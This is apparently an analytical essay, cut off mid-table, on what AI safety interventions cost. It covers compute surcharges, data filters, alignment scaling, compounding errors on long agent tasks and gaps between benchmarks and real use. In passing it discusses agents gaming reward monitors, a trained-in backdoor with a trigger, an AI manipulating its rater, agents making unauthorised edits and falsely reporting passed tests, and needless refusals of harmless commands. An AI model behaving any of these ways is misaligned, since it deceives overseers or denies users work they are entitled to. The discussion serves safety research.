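Sampling more answers helps only if something can pick out the good ones. Automatic tests do this for many programming problems, but no such check exists for a legal strategy or a research plan. An unreliable checker limits what sampling can achieve. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a treated model that is right half the time will be right on 75% of accepted answers, however many it samples. A baseline that is right 60% of the time would reach 82% with the same checker. The treated model could therefore use the checker to match the baseline's unchecked accuracy, but more sampling would not bring it up to the baseline's accuracy with the checker.

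Retries can also keep failing. Baker and colleagues let their unpenalised agent submit up to 32 solutions, stopping when the monitor found one free of cheating. Midway through training, the agent often used all 32 without success, which added 3,100% to inference compute and produced no usable answer. The same can happen with ordinary errors when attempts are not independent. For example, if a model always solves the same half of the problems, retrying the other half doesn't help.

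Delay is a separate limit on extra inference compute. A developer can draw several samples in parallel, so best-of-4 need not take four times as long, but a model must generate a chain of thought token by token. Someone waiting for a coding suggestion may not accept an answer that takes four times as long, even at no extra charge. OpenAI's comparison of small and large models did not account for waiting time.

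The gains from extra inference also tend to flatten. If each doubling of inference compute adds *s* points, making up a loss of *d* points takes a surcharge of

2^(d/s) − 1

If each doubling of inference compute adds three points, recovering a three-point loss takes 100% more compute, and recovering a six-point loss takes 300% more. Once a doubling adds only one point, recovering the same three-point loss takes 700% more. On tasks where longer reasoning makes models less accurate, extra reasoning would widen the gap.

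The extra compute a treated model needs to match the baseline therefore depends on how much compute the baseline used. A treated model may need little extra compute to match a baseline that reasons for a few seconds, but be unable to match the same baseline at maximum effort because the treated model's score levels off at a lower value. A developer should report the extra compute only where the treated model can reach the baseline's score, and report the remaining gap in points at higher levels of effort.

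## Fixed and proportional costs

A compute penalty grows with the training run, and an inference surcharge grows with use. Other costs of an intervention depend on neither, such as the examples that people label to train a data filter. If the training run costs K and inference over the model's lifetime costs U, then

total cost = F + aK + bU

F is the fixed part, which is the same for a run of any size. The share a covers everything that grows with the run, including compute lost to a penalty, and b is the surcharge on use. (If the penalty changes with scale, so does a.)

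Suppose an intervention costs $20 million to develop plus 2% of the run, and nothing in use.

| Cost of the run | Fixed part | 2% of the run | Total | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | 22% |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million | 4% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | 2.2% |

Under a fixed budget, the fixed part also reduces capability, because the money would otherwise have bought compute. A developer with $100 million has $80 million left for the run after paying the fixed part, and if the 2% is a compute penalty, that run is equivalent to $78.4 million of ordinary training. The same intervention would reduce the effective compute of a developer with $10 billion by about 2%.

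Paired small runs can measure a but not F, which the developer has to itemise separately. Judging the whole cost by a pilot would be badly misleading, since this intervention would cost twenty times as much as a $1 million run. A surcharge on use, by contrast, doesn't shrink relative to training cost as scale increases. If b were 1% and lifetime inference cost three times as much as training, the surcharge would add three percentage points to every row of the table.

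### Christiano's case for additive overhead

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued early on that nearly all of the overhead could be a fixed amount. He aimed for a modest additive overhead that did not depend on the difficulty of the task or the capability of the AI. His example was an agent trained to take the actions that its overseer would rate highest. The overseer could be slow and expensive. Christiano imagined it deliberating for several hours over a decision that took the agent a minute, and making hundreds of queries to equally capable AI assistants. But the developer needs these ratings only as training data. Once deployed, the agent acts without them, so b is zero.

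To limit the training cost, he proposed consulting the overseer in only a small random fraction ε of training episodes. Every episode earns a cheap reward R, such as the money the agent made. In the chosen episodes the overseer gives a rating A, and the agent receives an additional (A − R)/ε. The average reward is then

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A

so the agent is in effect training on the overseer's ratings, even though the overseer rarely looks. The drawback is noise, because the correction has a standard deviation of |A − R| × √(1/ε − 1). If the cheap reward is off by 0.1 and ε is 1%, the standard deviation is about 1. Christiano suggested training another model to predict the overseer's rating and using the prediction in place of R. If the prediction is off by only 0.01, the standard deviation falls to 0.1.

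Rating a fixed fraction ε of episodes still adds a cost that grows in proportion to training. If a rating costs 500 times as much as an ordinary episode and ε is 0.1%, training costs 50% more at every scale. The overhead is a fixed amount only if the total number of ratings levels off as runs get larger. Christiano thought it might, because the number should depend on how much harder it is to learn what people approve of than to learn the task alone. If a million ratings were enough, at $20 each, they would add $20 million to a run of any size.

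Rare misbehaviour makes this less likely. If a model does something harmful in one episode in 10,000 and the overseer checks a random 1% of episodes, the overseer sees one harmful episode for every million the model runs. Christiano acknowledged that the need to handle adversarial errors sets the technical lower limit on how often to consult the overseer. He also assumed, as plausible but not certain, that the overseer's rating captures everything the agent can tell about the value of an action.

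He thought society could probably coordinate well enough to cope with aligned AI that was 10% more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive. He still thought developers should aim for zero overhead, because he suspected that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would turn out to be completely impractical.

Critics expected a deeper conflict between safety and performance. One argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist in principle but, for many messy practical reasons, would take far more resources to build than unaligned ones. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger cites keeping a human in the loop as an example of a trade-off that is likely to persist. Human approval adds to the cost of using a system, and its share of that cost grows as AI gets cheaper. If an agent's action becomes ten times cheaper and the human check still costs the same,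 the check becomes ten times as expensive relative to the action.

Christiano replied to such doubts that the theoretical question is whether overhead grows linearly or more slowly. He had seen no strong argument for linear growth but conceded that some unsolved problems in his own approach might eventually lead to one.

Leike's account of InstructGPT in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* fits the additive view. He guessed, very roughly, that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and thought most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. If so, the same work would have cost 0.5–2% as much as developing a model ten times as expensive. The guess is now only of historical interest because it describes an early pipeline built around human labels, before developers did large RL runs for reasoning. Leike also noted that larger models justify larger alignment teams. A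 company's alignment spending can therefore look proportional even if the necessary part is fixed.

### What a data filter costs

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the costs of a pretraining filter in unusual detail. The filter was meant to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning knowledge related to biological weapons, using a harmless body of biology as a proxy. A large language model extracted technical terms from papers on the subject, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. It flagged 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a short final training stage on more specialised text.

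The strict filter removed every flagged document. The two-stage version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless. A cautious setting of this version removed 4.96% of annealing documents. A looser setting removed 2.02% of annealing documents and 0.94% of pretraining documents.

Building and running the two-stage filter for both stages of training took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Building it took about 0.58%, mainly for having a language model label and rewrite example documents, and running it took about 0.25%. The compute for building the filter is fixed, and the compute for running it grows with the amount of text. Training compute grows faster, with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, with the model and its data each about 56 times as large, the same filter would take about 0.005% of the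 training compute.

Filtering looks smaller relative to training when measured in FLOP than in chip-hours. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours. That is 14% of the roughly 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size. Part of the gap between the two measures may come from the search for blocked terms, which runs on ordinary processors and could leave the H100s idle.

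The compute figure also leaves out earlier work. The labelled papers came from a project whose team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which is nearly six times the cost of one of Tice and colleagues' training runs but only 0.02% of a $1 billion run. Failed attempts also cost money. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained on synthetic documents containing false biology, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

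The remaining cost is lost capability. The table gives percentage scores for one model per setting. The biothreat score averages results from two question formats, and the general scores come from MMLU, HellaSwag, Lambada and a test of physical common sense.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biothreat questions | General average | Without Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
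| Strict | Strict | 29.9 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| Strict | Two-stage | 30.4 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Two-stage | Strict | 31.0 | 56.2 | 58.7 |

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering did not degrade unrelated capabilities, and these scores broadly agree. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from Lambada, where one filtered model scored seven points above the baseline. On the other three tests, the filtered models range from 0.8 points below the baseline to 0.2 above. If doubling the compute would add four points, a loss of 0.8 points is a compute penalty of 13%, so the uncertainty about lost capability is much larger than the 0.83% spent on filtering.

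The filter's low cost matters only if the filter works for the behaviour in question. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Scheming is partly a tendency, so a developer might need to add other interventions, which would bring their own costs.

### Other interventions by type of cost

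The table classifies several interventions by how their costs grow. Monitoring is a safeguard outside training, included for comparison.

| Intervention | Fixed | Grows with training | Grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Labels and classifier | Scanning the text; any lost capability | Nothing |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | Designing the scenarios | Writing the documents, if their share stays constant; any lost capability | Nothing |
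| Approval of each step | Instructions for the overseer and tests of its judgement | Rating the steps; missed strategies | Nothing |
| No reward pressure on the chain of thought | Checks that graders never see it | Forgone improvement in reasoning | Longer reasoning |
| Monitoring | Building and testing the monitor | Nothing | A surcharge on every monitored task |

Some entries depend on facts that nobody has established. Tice and colleagues point out that adding documents requires no new algorithm or architecture, which keeps the fixed part low, but it is unclear whether a larger run needs more documents. If the documents must always make up 1% of the text, and a model as large as the one being trained writes them, they add about 0.3% to the training compute at every scale. If five billion tokens are enough for any model, that share shrinks towards zero as runs grow. Tice and colleagues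 trained models of only one size, so their results fit both possibilities.

### Costs that grow more slowly than the model

Effort can also increase with scale without keeping up with it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, an October 2026 preprint by a single author, Jeremy Canale, describes this with an exponent. The alignment burden B is the effort that a particular method needs to bring a model with N parameters to a fixed safety target:

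B(N) = kN^α

The alignment burden is fixed when the exponent α is 0 and proportional to model size N when α is 1. Canale compares this burden with a budget proportional to N, so as N grows, alignment takes a shrinking share of the budget if α is below 1 and a growing share if α is above 1.

This measures effort rather than lost capability. The only check on capability is that accuracy stays within two points of its starting value. The table gives the exponents for effort measured in compute.

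| Target | Models | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Avoiding common false answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Not stating risky dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Not echoing the user's views | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

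For the spam classifiers, Canale reanalysed public data from models trained against text altered to fool them. The compute needed to cut the attack's success rate to 10% fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest. But the smaller models had trained for more rounds on a different schedule, which may have inflated the compute they needed and made the exponent too low. None of the models reached the 10% target when trained against a weaker attack.

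The larger models started much closer to the 10% target for false answers, which may be why the cost looks fixed. Before correction, the share of false answers fell from 53% to 12% as model size increased. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its initial rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

Two cases remain undetermined. The interval for echoing the user's views includes 1, so the burden may or may not grow in proportion to model size. The other case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that Canale planted in the model and that appears only after a trigger phrase. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size tested. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The test without the trigger is the closest to scheming, and the number of examples needed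 to reach the target there is unknown. Part of the backdoor's persistence may be an artefact, because the safety training could counteract the parameters that held the backdoor but could not change them.

Extrapolating from small models can underestimate how fast total effort grows, because the fastest-growing problem makes up more of the total in larger models. Canale's proof of this assumes that each problem follows its own power law, so it does not cover problems that level off or disappear. For risky dispositions, an exploratory fit gives an exponent of 0.99 near 72 billion parameters, about twice the exponent for the whole range. Scaling from 72 billion to a trillion parameters would multiply the effort by 3.5 with the lower exponent and by 14 with the higher one.

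These figures also omit some expenses. Canale did not count the cost of finding the failures to correct, and evaluation took 45–71% of the GPU time for models with 3 billion or more parameters.

### Costs confined to a few tasks

A developer may not need to pay for an expensive safeguard on every task. If the treated tasks normally use a share f of inference compute, and the safeguard multiplies their cost by m, then

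b = f(m − 1)

A safeguard that multiplies a task's compute by 100 adds only 9.9% to total compute if it applies to 0.1% of the workload. So a method that would take far too much compute for a general chatbot may be practical for agents that can change the developer's own training code.

The compute added by a safeguard applied only to dangerous tasks depends on those tasks' share of total compute, which may exceed their share of tasks because dangerous tasks may be unusually long. If the safeguard multiplies a task's compute by 100, and the 0.1% of tasks that are dangerous use 2% of the compute, it adds 198% to the total. Classification errors can also increase the total. If tasks are equally long and 0.1% are dangerous, applying the safeguard to only the dangerous ones adds 9.9%, but using a classifier that catches all of these and also flags 1% of the harmless ones raises the increase to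 about 109%.

A scheming model might also misbehave on a task that looks routine. Restricting permissions therefore helps more than trying to predict which tasks are dangerous. If only a few agents can change training code or release a model, the developer knows where to use the expensive safeguard.

A change to pretraining affects everything the model does, so if only some users are meant to lose an ability, the developer needs a second model or a way to restore the ability for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the removed knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness if anyone can download the model. But a company that controls access could give vetted users a database of the removed material, so that only other users would lose the ability.

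### Fixed costs that recur

Calling a cost fixed assumes that the technique will keep working. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) distinguishes problems with a one-time solution from those that need continuing work. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals with trivial overhead, whereas computer security needs new work whenever the underlying technology changes. He thinks most problems are a mixture, needing one large solution and then smaller amounts of continuing work.

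In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano says he would be happy with an alignment technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems. He worries about techniques that will keep working only if people discover something they don't yet know. For example, a user could train an AI by pressing a button to reward good work. This works while the user can judge the results. Once the AI is better at the task than the user, it learns to produce plans that look good to the user, and it has a reason to manipulate the user into pressing the button.

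Leike expected the same problem with the methods used for InstructGPT. He argued that once people struggle to evaluate a model's work, developers will need AI to help them, and that making the existing pipeline faster will not provide that help.

If a technique stops working for later runs, the developer has to pay F again. Suppose it plans three runs costing $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion, and the technique for the first run costs $20 million to develop. If that technique works for all three, its fixed cost is 0.15% of the runs' total cost. If each run needs a new technique that costs twice as much as the last, the three techniques cost $140 million, or 1.1%. If each new technique costs four times as much as the last, they cost $420 million, or 3.2%, and the share keeps rising with further runs because development costs grow faster than the cost of the runs.

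Money may not be enough, since a developer can't buy a technique that nobody has invented. Cotton-Barratt expects the ratio of required safety spending to capability spending to peak at some level of capability and later settle at a lower value. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. An estimate of F from current models should therefore state the capability level up to which the developer expects the technique to work. For approved steps, that might be the level at which the overseer can no longer judge whether a step is sensible.

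## How small per-step losses compound on long tasks

Most capability tests score one answer to one question. An agent takes hundreds of actions in sequence, such as running commands and editing files, and a single bad one can ruin the task. An intervention that barely changes the score on short tests can therefore make an agent fail many of its long tasks.

### The compounding formula

Let p be the per-step reliability, which is the probability that the agent completes one step without an error that ruins the task. If p is the same at every step and errors are independent, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its 50% horizon, measured in steps, is the length at which this probability falls to one half:

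n₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Suppose that an intervention lowers p from 99.9% to 99.8%.

| Steps in the task | Baseline success | Treated success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 693 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% |

The horizon falls from about 693 steps to 346. On a test of single steps, the developer would need about 23,500 steps per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100-step tasks, it would need about 250 tasks per arm, or 25,000 steps. Longer tests therefore don't save compute, but they do capture things the formula leaves out, such as the agent's ability to correct its own mistakes.

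When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the error rate halves the horizon.

### From a shorter horizon to a delay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon by how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR times skilled people on most of them. An agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve of success against human time and finds the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, which the agent often finishes much faster.

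If horizons double every D months, a shorter horizon amounts to a delay of

delay = D × log₂(baseline horizon / treated horizon)

Halving the horizon sets the developer back by one doubling time, D. If D is four months, the intervention above causes a delay of about four months. This is another estimate of the same loss as the compute-based delay, so adding the two would count the loss twice.

Published doubling times range from about three to seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, using models released from 2019 to early 2025. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a 3.6-month figure from The Information.

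Much of the difference comes from the period covered, because progress has been faster since 2024. A short period also contains few models, so a couple of noisy estimates can change the slope. The measurements also changed. The January update used a larger task suite and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models, and in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. A developer should use the doubling time of its own models if it has one, and otherwise report the delay as a range.

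The delay also depends on whether the intervention adds a fixed amount to the per-step error rate or raises that rate by a fixed percentage. The table shows a fixed loss of 0.1 percentage points per step at three levels of baseline reliability.

| Reliability per step | Horizon in steps | Delay if D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 99% → 98.9% | 69 → 63 | 17 days |
| 99.9% → 99.8% | 693 → 346 | 4 months |
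| 99.99% → 99.89% | 6,931 → 630 | 14 months |

An intervention that instead made errors 10% more frequent would shorten the horizon by 9% and set the developer back about 17 days at every level. Small models make many errors, so the two kinds of intervention can look identical in a pair of small models. The developer needs paired runs at several sizes to see whether the added error shrinks as the baseline improves.

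### How well anyone can measure a horizon

Absolute horizons for the best models are very uncertain. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite provided little evidence of its upper limit. The interval spans nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

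METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Faisal, citing The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

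Horizons appear to be far shorter on companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. A developer estimating a delay for its own agents should therefore run both arms on its own kind of task.

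The time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original suite, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Under the compounding formula, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon, so Opus 4.5's would have been 93 minutes.

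METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Whether the risk per step is constant

The best-known argument for a constant risk is Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which reanalysed Kwa and colleagues' results on 170 tasks. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

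Ord had doubts about the constant-risk model from the start, because people in the same data did better on long tasks than it predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under constant risk implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might combine people of different ability.

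In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis, which used a more flexible curve:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the length scale. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. METR's curve still fitted slightly better, and the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differed 20-fold. Ord concluded that such horizons are very uncertain.

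In OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks, success rates also fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks estimated at two to four hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight. Under a constant risk, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving 21% for the longer tasks.

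A curve of this kind can fall even if the agent's hourly risk of failure on each task stays constant. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is then 50% at one hour and 41% at two, instead of the 25% that a single constant risk would give, because most of the agents still working after the first hour have easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

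Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR-style curves can't rule out a risk that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated runs of the same task help separate hard tasks from bad luck. In METR's run-level data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk within tasks. For all five frontier models in the older release, Zhao's estimates pointed to a rising risk. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or only estimated how long they would take. Zhao assumes, among other things, that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. The second assumption can't be tested on these data because nobody observed the same task at two lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

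Experiments that vary the length of one task avoid this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 such runs across 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric decline predicted by the compounding formula fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to that point. An intervention that moved such a drop from 500 steps to 300 would appear harmless on any test shorter than 300 steps. The type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the model did, so a result from one kind of task may not hold for another.

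Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution by giving models the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task. Like the formula, their results link small gains in single-step accuracy to very large gains in the length of task a model can complete. They also found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models were just as susceptible, but letting models think before answering reduced the effect. An intervention that causes a few extra errors could therefore lead to more errors in later steps, and one that shortens a model's reasoning might make this effect stronger.

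Taken together, these studies support compounding as a general pattern, but they do not support using one constant p for all tasks.

### Correlated failures

An agent's failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose an intervention doubles the agent's risk of failure at every step. If the agent used to succeed at a task with probability q, it now succeeds with probability q². If every task started at 50%, average success would fall to 25%. If instead a third of tasks start at 100%, a third at 50% and a third at 0%, only the middle third changes, and the average falls from 50% to about 42%.

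The developer can estimate this effect without training the treated model, because q² is also the probability that two independent baseline runs both succeed. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon at which four runs all succeed was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under Zhao's model, requiring two successes (or doubling the risk) would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of two and a half months instead of four.

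This helps only if the intervention makes existing weaknesses worse. Suppose it instead causes random new failures, with a 50% chance of at least one fatal failure over the whole task. Success then falls by half even on tasks the agent always completed, and the average drops from 50% to 25%, as in the simple formula. A developer should therefore check the tasks the baseline always solves, because new failures there suggest that the intervention is causing these more harmful random failures.

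Both arms should attempt the same tasks. In the example with thirds, detecting a fall from 50% to 42% takes about 560 runs per arm if every run uses a different task, but about 165 per arm if both arms attempt the same set.

### Recovery, uneven steps and retries

So far every error has been fatal. Let ε be the probability of making an error on a step and c the probability that the agent catches the error and repairs it before it does lasting damage. Then

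p = 1 − ε(1 − c)

| | Errors per step | Share caught | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 90% | 6,931 |
| More errors | 0.2% | 90% | 3,465 |
| Weaker recovery | 0.1% | 80% | 3,465 |
| More errors, better recovery | 0.2% | 96% | 8,664 |

If the agent catches 90% of its errors, doubling the errors lowers success at 100 steps only from 99.0% to 98.0%. The horizon still halves, because recovery lengthens it tenfold at both error rates. Reduced recovery does as much harm as extra errors, and single-step tests can't detect it. Small models may also give a poor estimate of the loss in recovery. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

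Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent that has a 99.99% chance of success on each of 99 routine steps and a 91% chance on one hard decision completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. If an intervention doubles the error rate on the routine steps, success falls to 89%. If it doubles the error rate on the hard decision, success falls to 81%. A per-step average taken mostly from routine work would miss the larger loss.

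Retries can turn a large drop in success into a modest increase in compute. Suppose a 1,000-step task has a reliable test after every 100 steps, and the agent can repeat any stage that fails. The baseline then needs about 1,105 steps on average and the treated agent about 1,222, or 11% more. Without the tests, the baseline would succeed 37% of the time and the treated agent 14%.

Many real tasks don't allow retries. An agent can't take back an email or a payment, and it may not be able to restore a deleted database. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR describes very few of its tasks as punishing, so its suite may understate how much an extra error matters in work where mistakes are permanent.

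### Refusals, pauses and shorter plans

Some safety training makes an agent occasionally refuse a harmless command. If this happens once in 1,000 steps and each refusal ends the task, the training halves a 693-step horizon, as in the first example. If the agent instead explains the problem and tries another permitted route, it may lose only a few steps. So the developer should measure how often refusals end a task rather than how often the agent refuses.

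Pausing for permission mostly just delays the work if somebody is there to answer. An agent that asks once every 50 steps would pause 13 times during a 693-step task, which adds over two hours if each pause lasts ten minutes. An agent working overnight with nobody to answer stops at its first question. If it has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without stopping, however capable it is. The developer can reduce these delays by letting people approve a group of similar actions in advance, or by letting the agent work on other parts of the task while it waits.

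Training on short episodes could weaken an agent's planning, and the size of the loss depends on how often the agent plans. If the agent plans once at the start and the intervention adds a 5% chance of a fatally bad plan, success falls by 5% at every task length, and a 693-step horizon becomes about 642. If the agent replans every 50 steps and each new plan carries the same added risk, the losses compound, and the horizon falls to about 340. Testing only the agent's first plan would give the same result in both cases.

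### When an intervention makes agents more reliable

Unauthorised actions and false reports of success are also errors that can ruin a task. An agent that edits files outside its assignment may break something it needs later. Suppose these errors account for 0.03 percentage points of a 0.1% error rate. An intervention that removes two-thirds of them but adds 0.01 points of needless refusals lowers the error rate to 0.09%. The horizon grows from 693 steps to 770, which equals about 18 days of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

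False reports hide other errors. If an agent says that a test passed when it didn't, neither its supervisor nor the agent itself has a reason to go back and look for the problem later. Suppose that honest reporting raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 75%. This doubles the horizon from 1,386 to 2,773 steps, which would offset a doubling of the raw error rate by the same intervention. OpenAI's training against covert actions might have this kind of effect.

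An honest error report helps only if someone acts on it, so a benchmark that ends when the agent says it has finished will not show the benefit. To measure it, the developer should let both agents continue after an admitted error, with the same step limit and the same human help, and then check the finished work. Horizon estimates also depend on how evaluators score cheating.

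## Why benchmark losses can misstate commercial losses

A developer's management will eventually ask how much revenue an intervention would cost, and this can't be read directly from a loss in benchmark points or hours of time horizon. Customers need the model to succeed at their own tasks, which differ from those in the test. They also have to be able to use the result without much repair, value it at more than its price, and prefer this model to a rival's. A two-point drop in a test score may therefore have no effect on sales, or it may drive away most customers.

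### Saturated tests and partial credit

A test that is too easy can hide a loss completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A somewhat weaker version of the model might also score 100% on ExploitBench. Suppose a baseline model fails on 0.1% of tasks and the treated model fails on 1%. On a test of 50 such tasks, the chance of a perfect score is 95% for the baseline and 61% for the treated model. The most likely result is a tie, although customers would see ten times as many failures with the treated model.

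Scores that give partial credit can differ widely from the share of tasks a model completes, and can rank models differently. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 tasks from professional workflows and lists both measures. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.1% versus 71.6%) but passes one task fewer. A customer who can use only finished work cares about the pass rate, while one who expects to finish the job by hand may care more about the score.

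### Passing the tests and satisfying reviewers

Even code that passes a benchmark's tests may not be usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. 38% of attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written and the agent couldn't see. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none could be added to the project's main code without further work. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, while the issues had taken people an average of 1.3 hours to resolve from scratch.

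Missing tests and untidy formatting were roughly as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed. Only four submissions passed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests an intervention could make a model's work harder to use without changing its score. If repair time rose from 26 minutes to 35, the time saved on a 78-minute job would fall from 52 minutes to 43, or 17%.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes, or PRs) for three projects. The PRs addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and the maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written PRs that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of these.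 After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written PRs that passed the tests.

The reasons for rejection show differences that the benchmark misses. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well below that of Anthropic's models. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

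In this invented example, the test score is misleading for both treated models. A developer comparing two models should therefore multiply the share of work that passes the tests by the share of passing work that reviewers accept.

| Model | Passes the tests | Accepted if it passes | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 50% | 30% |
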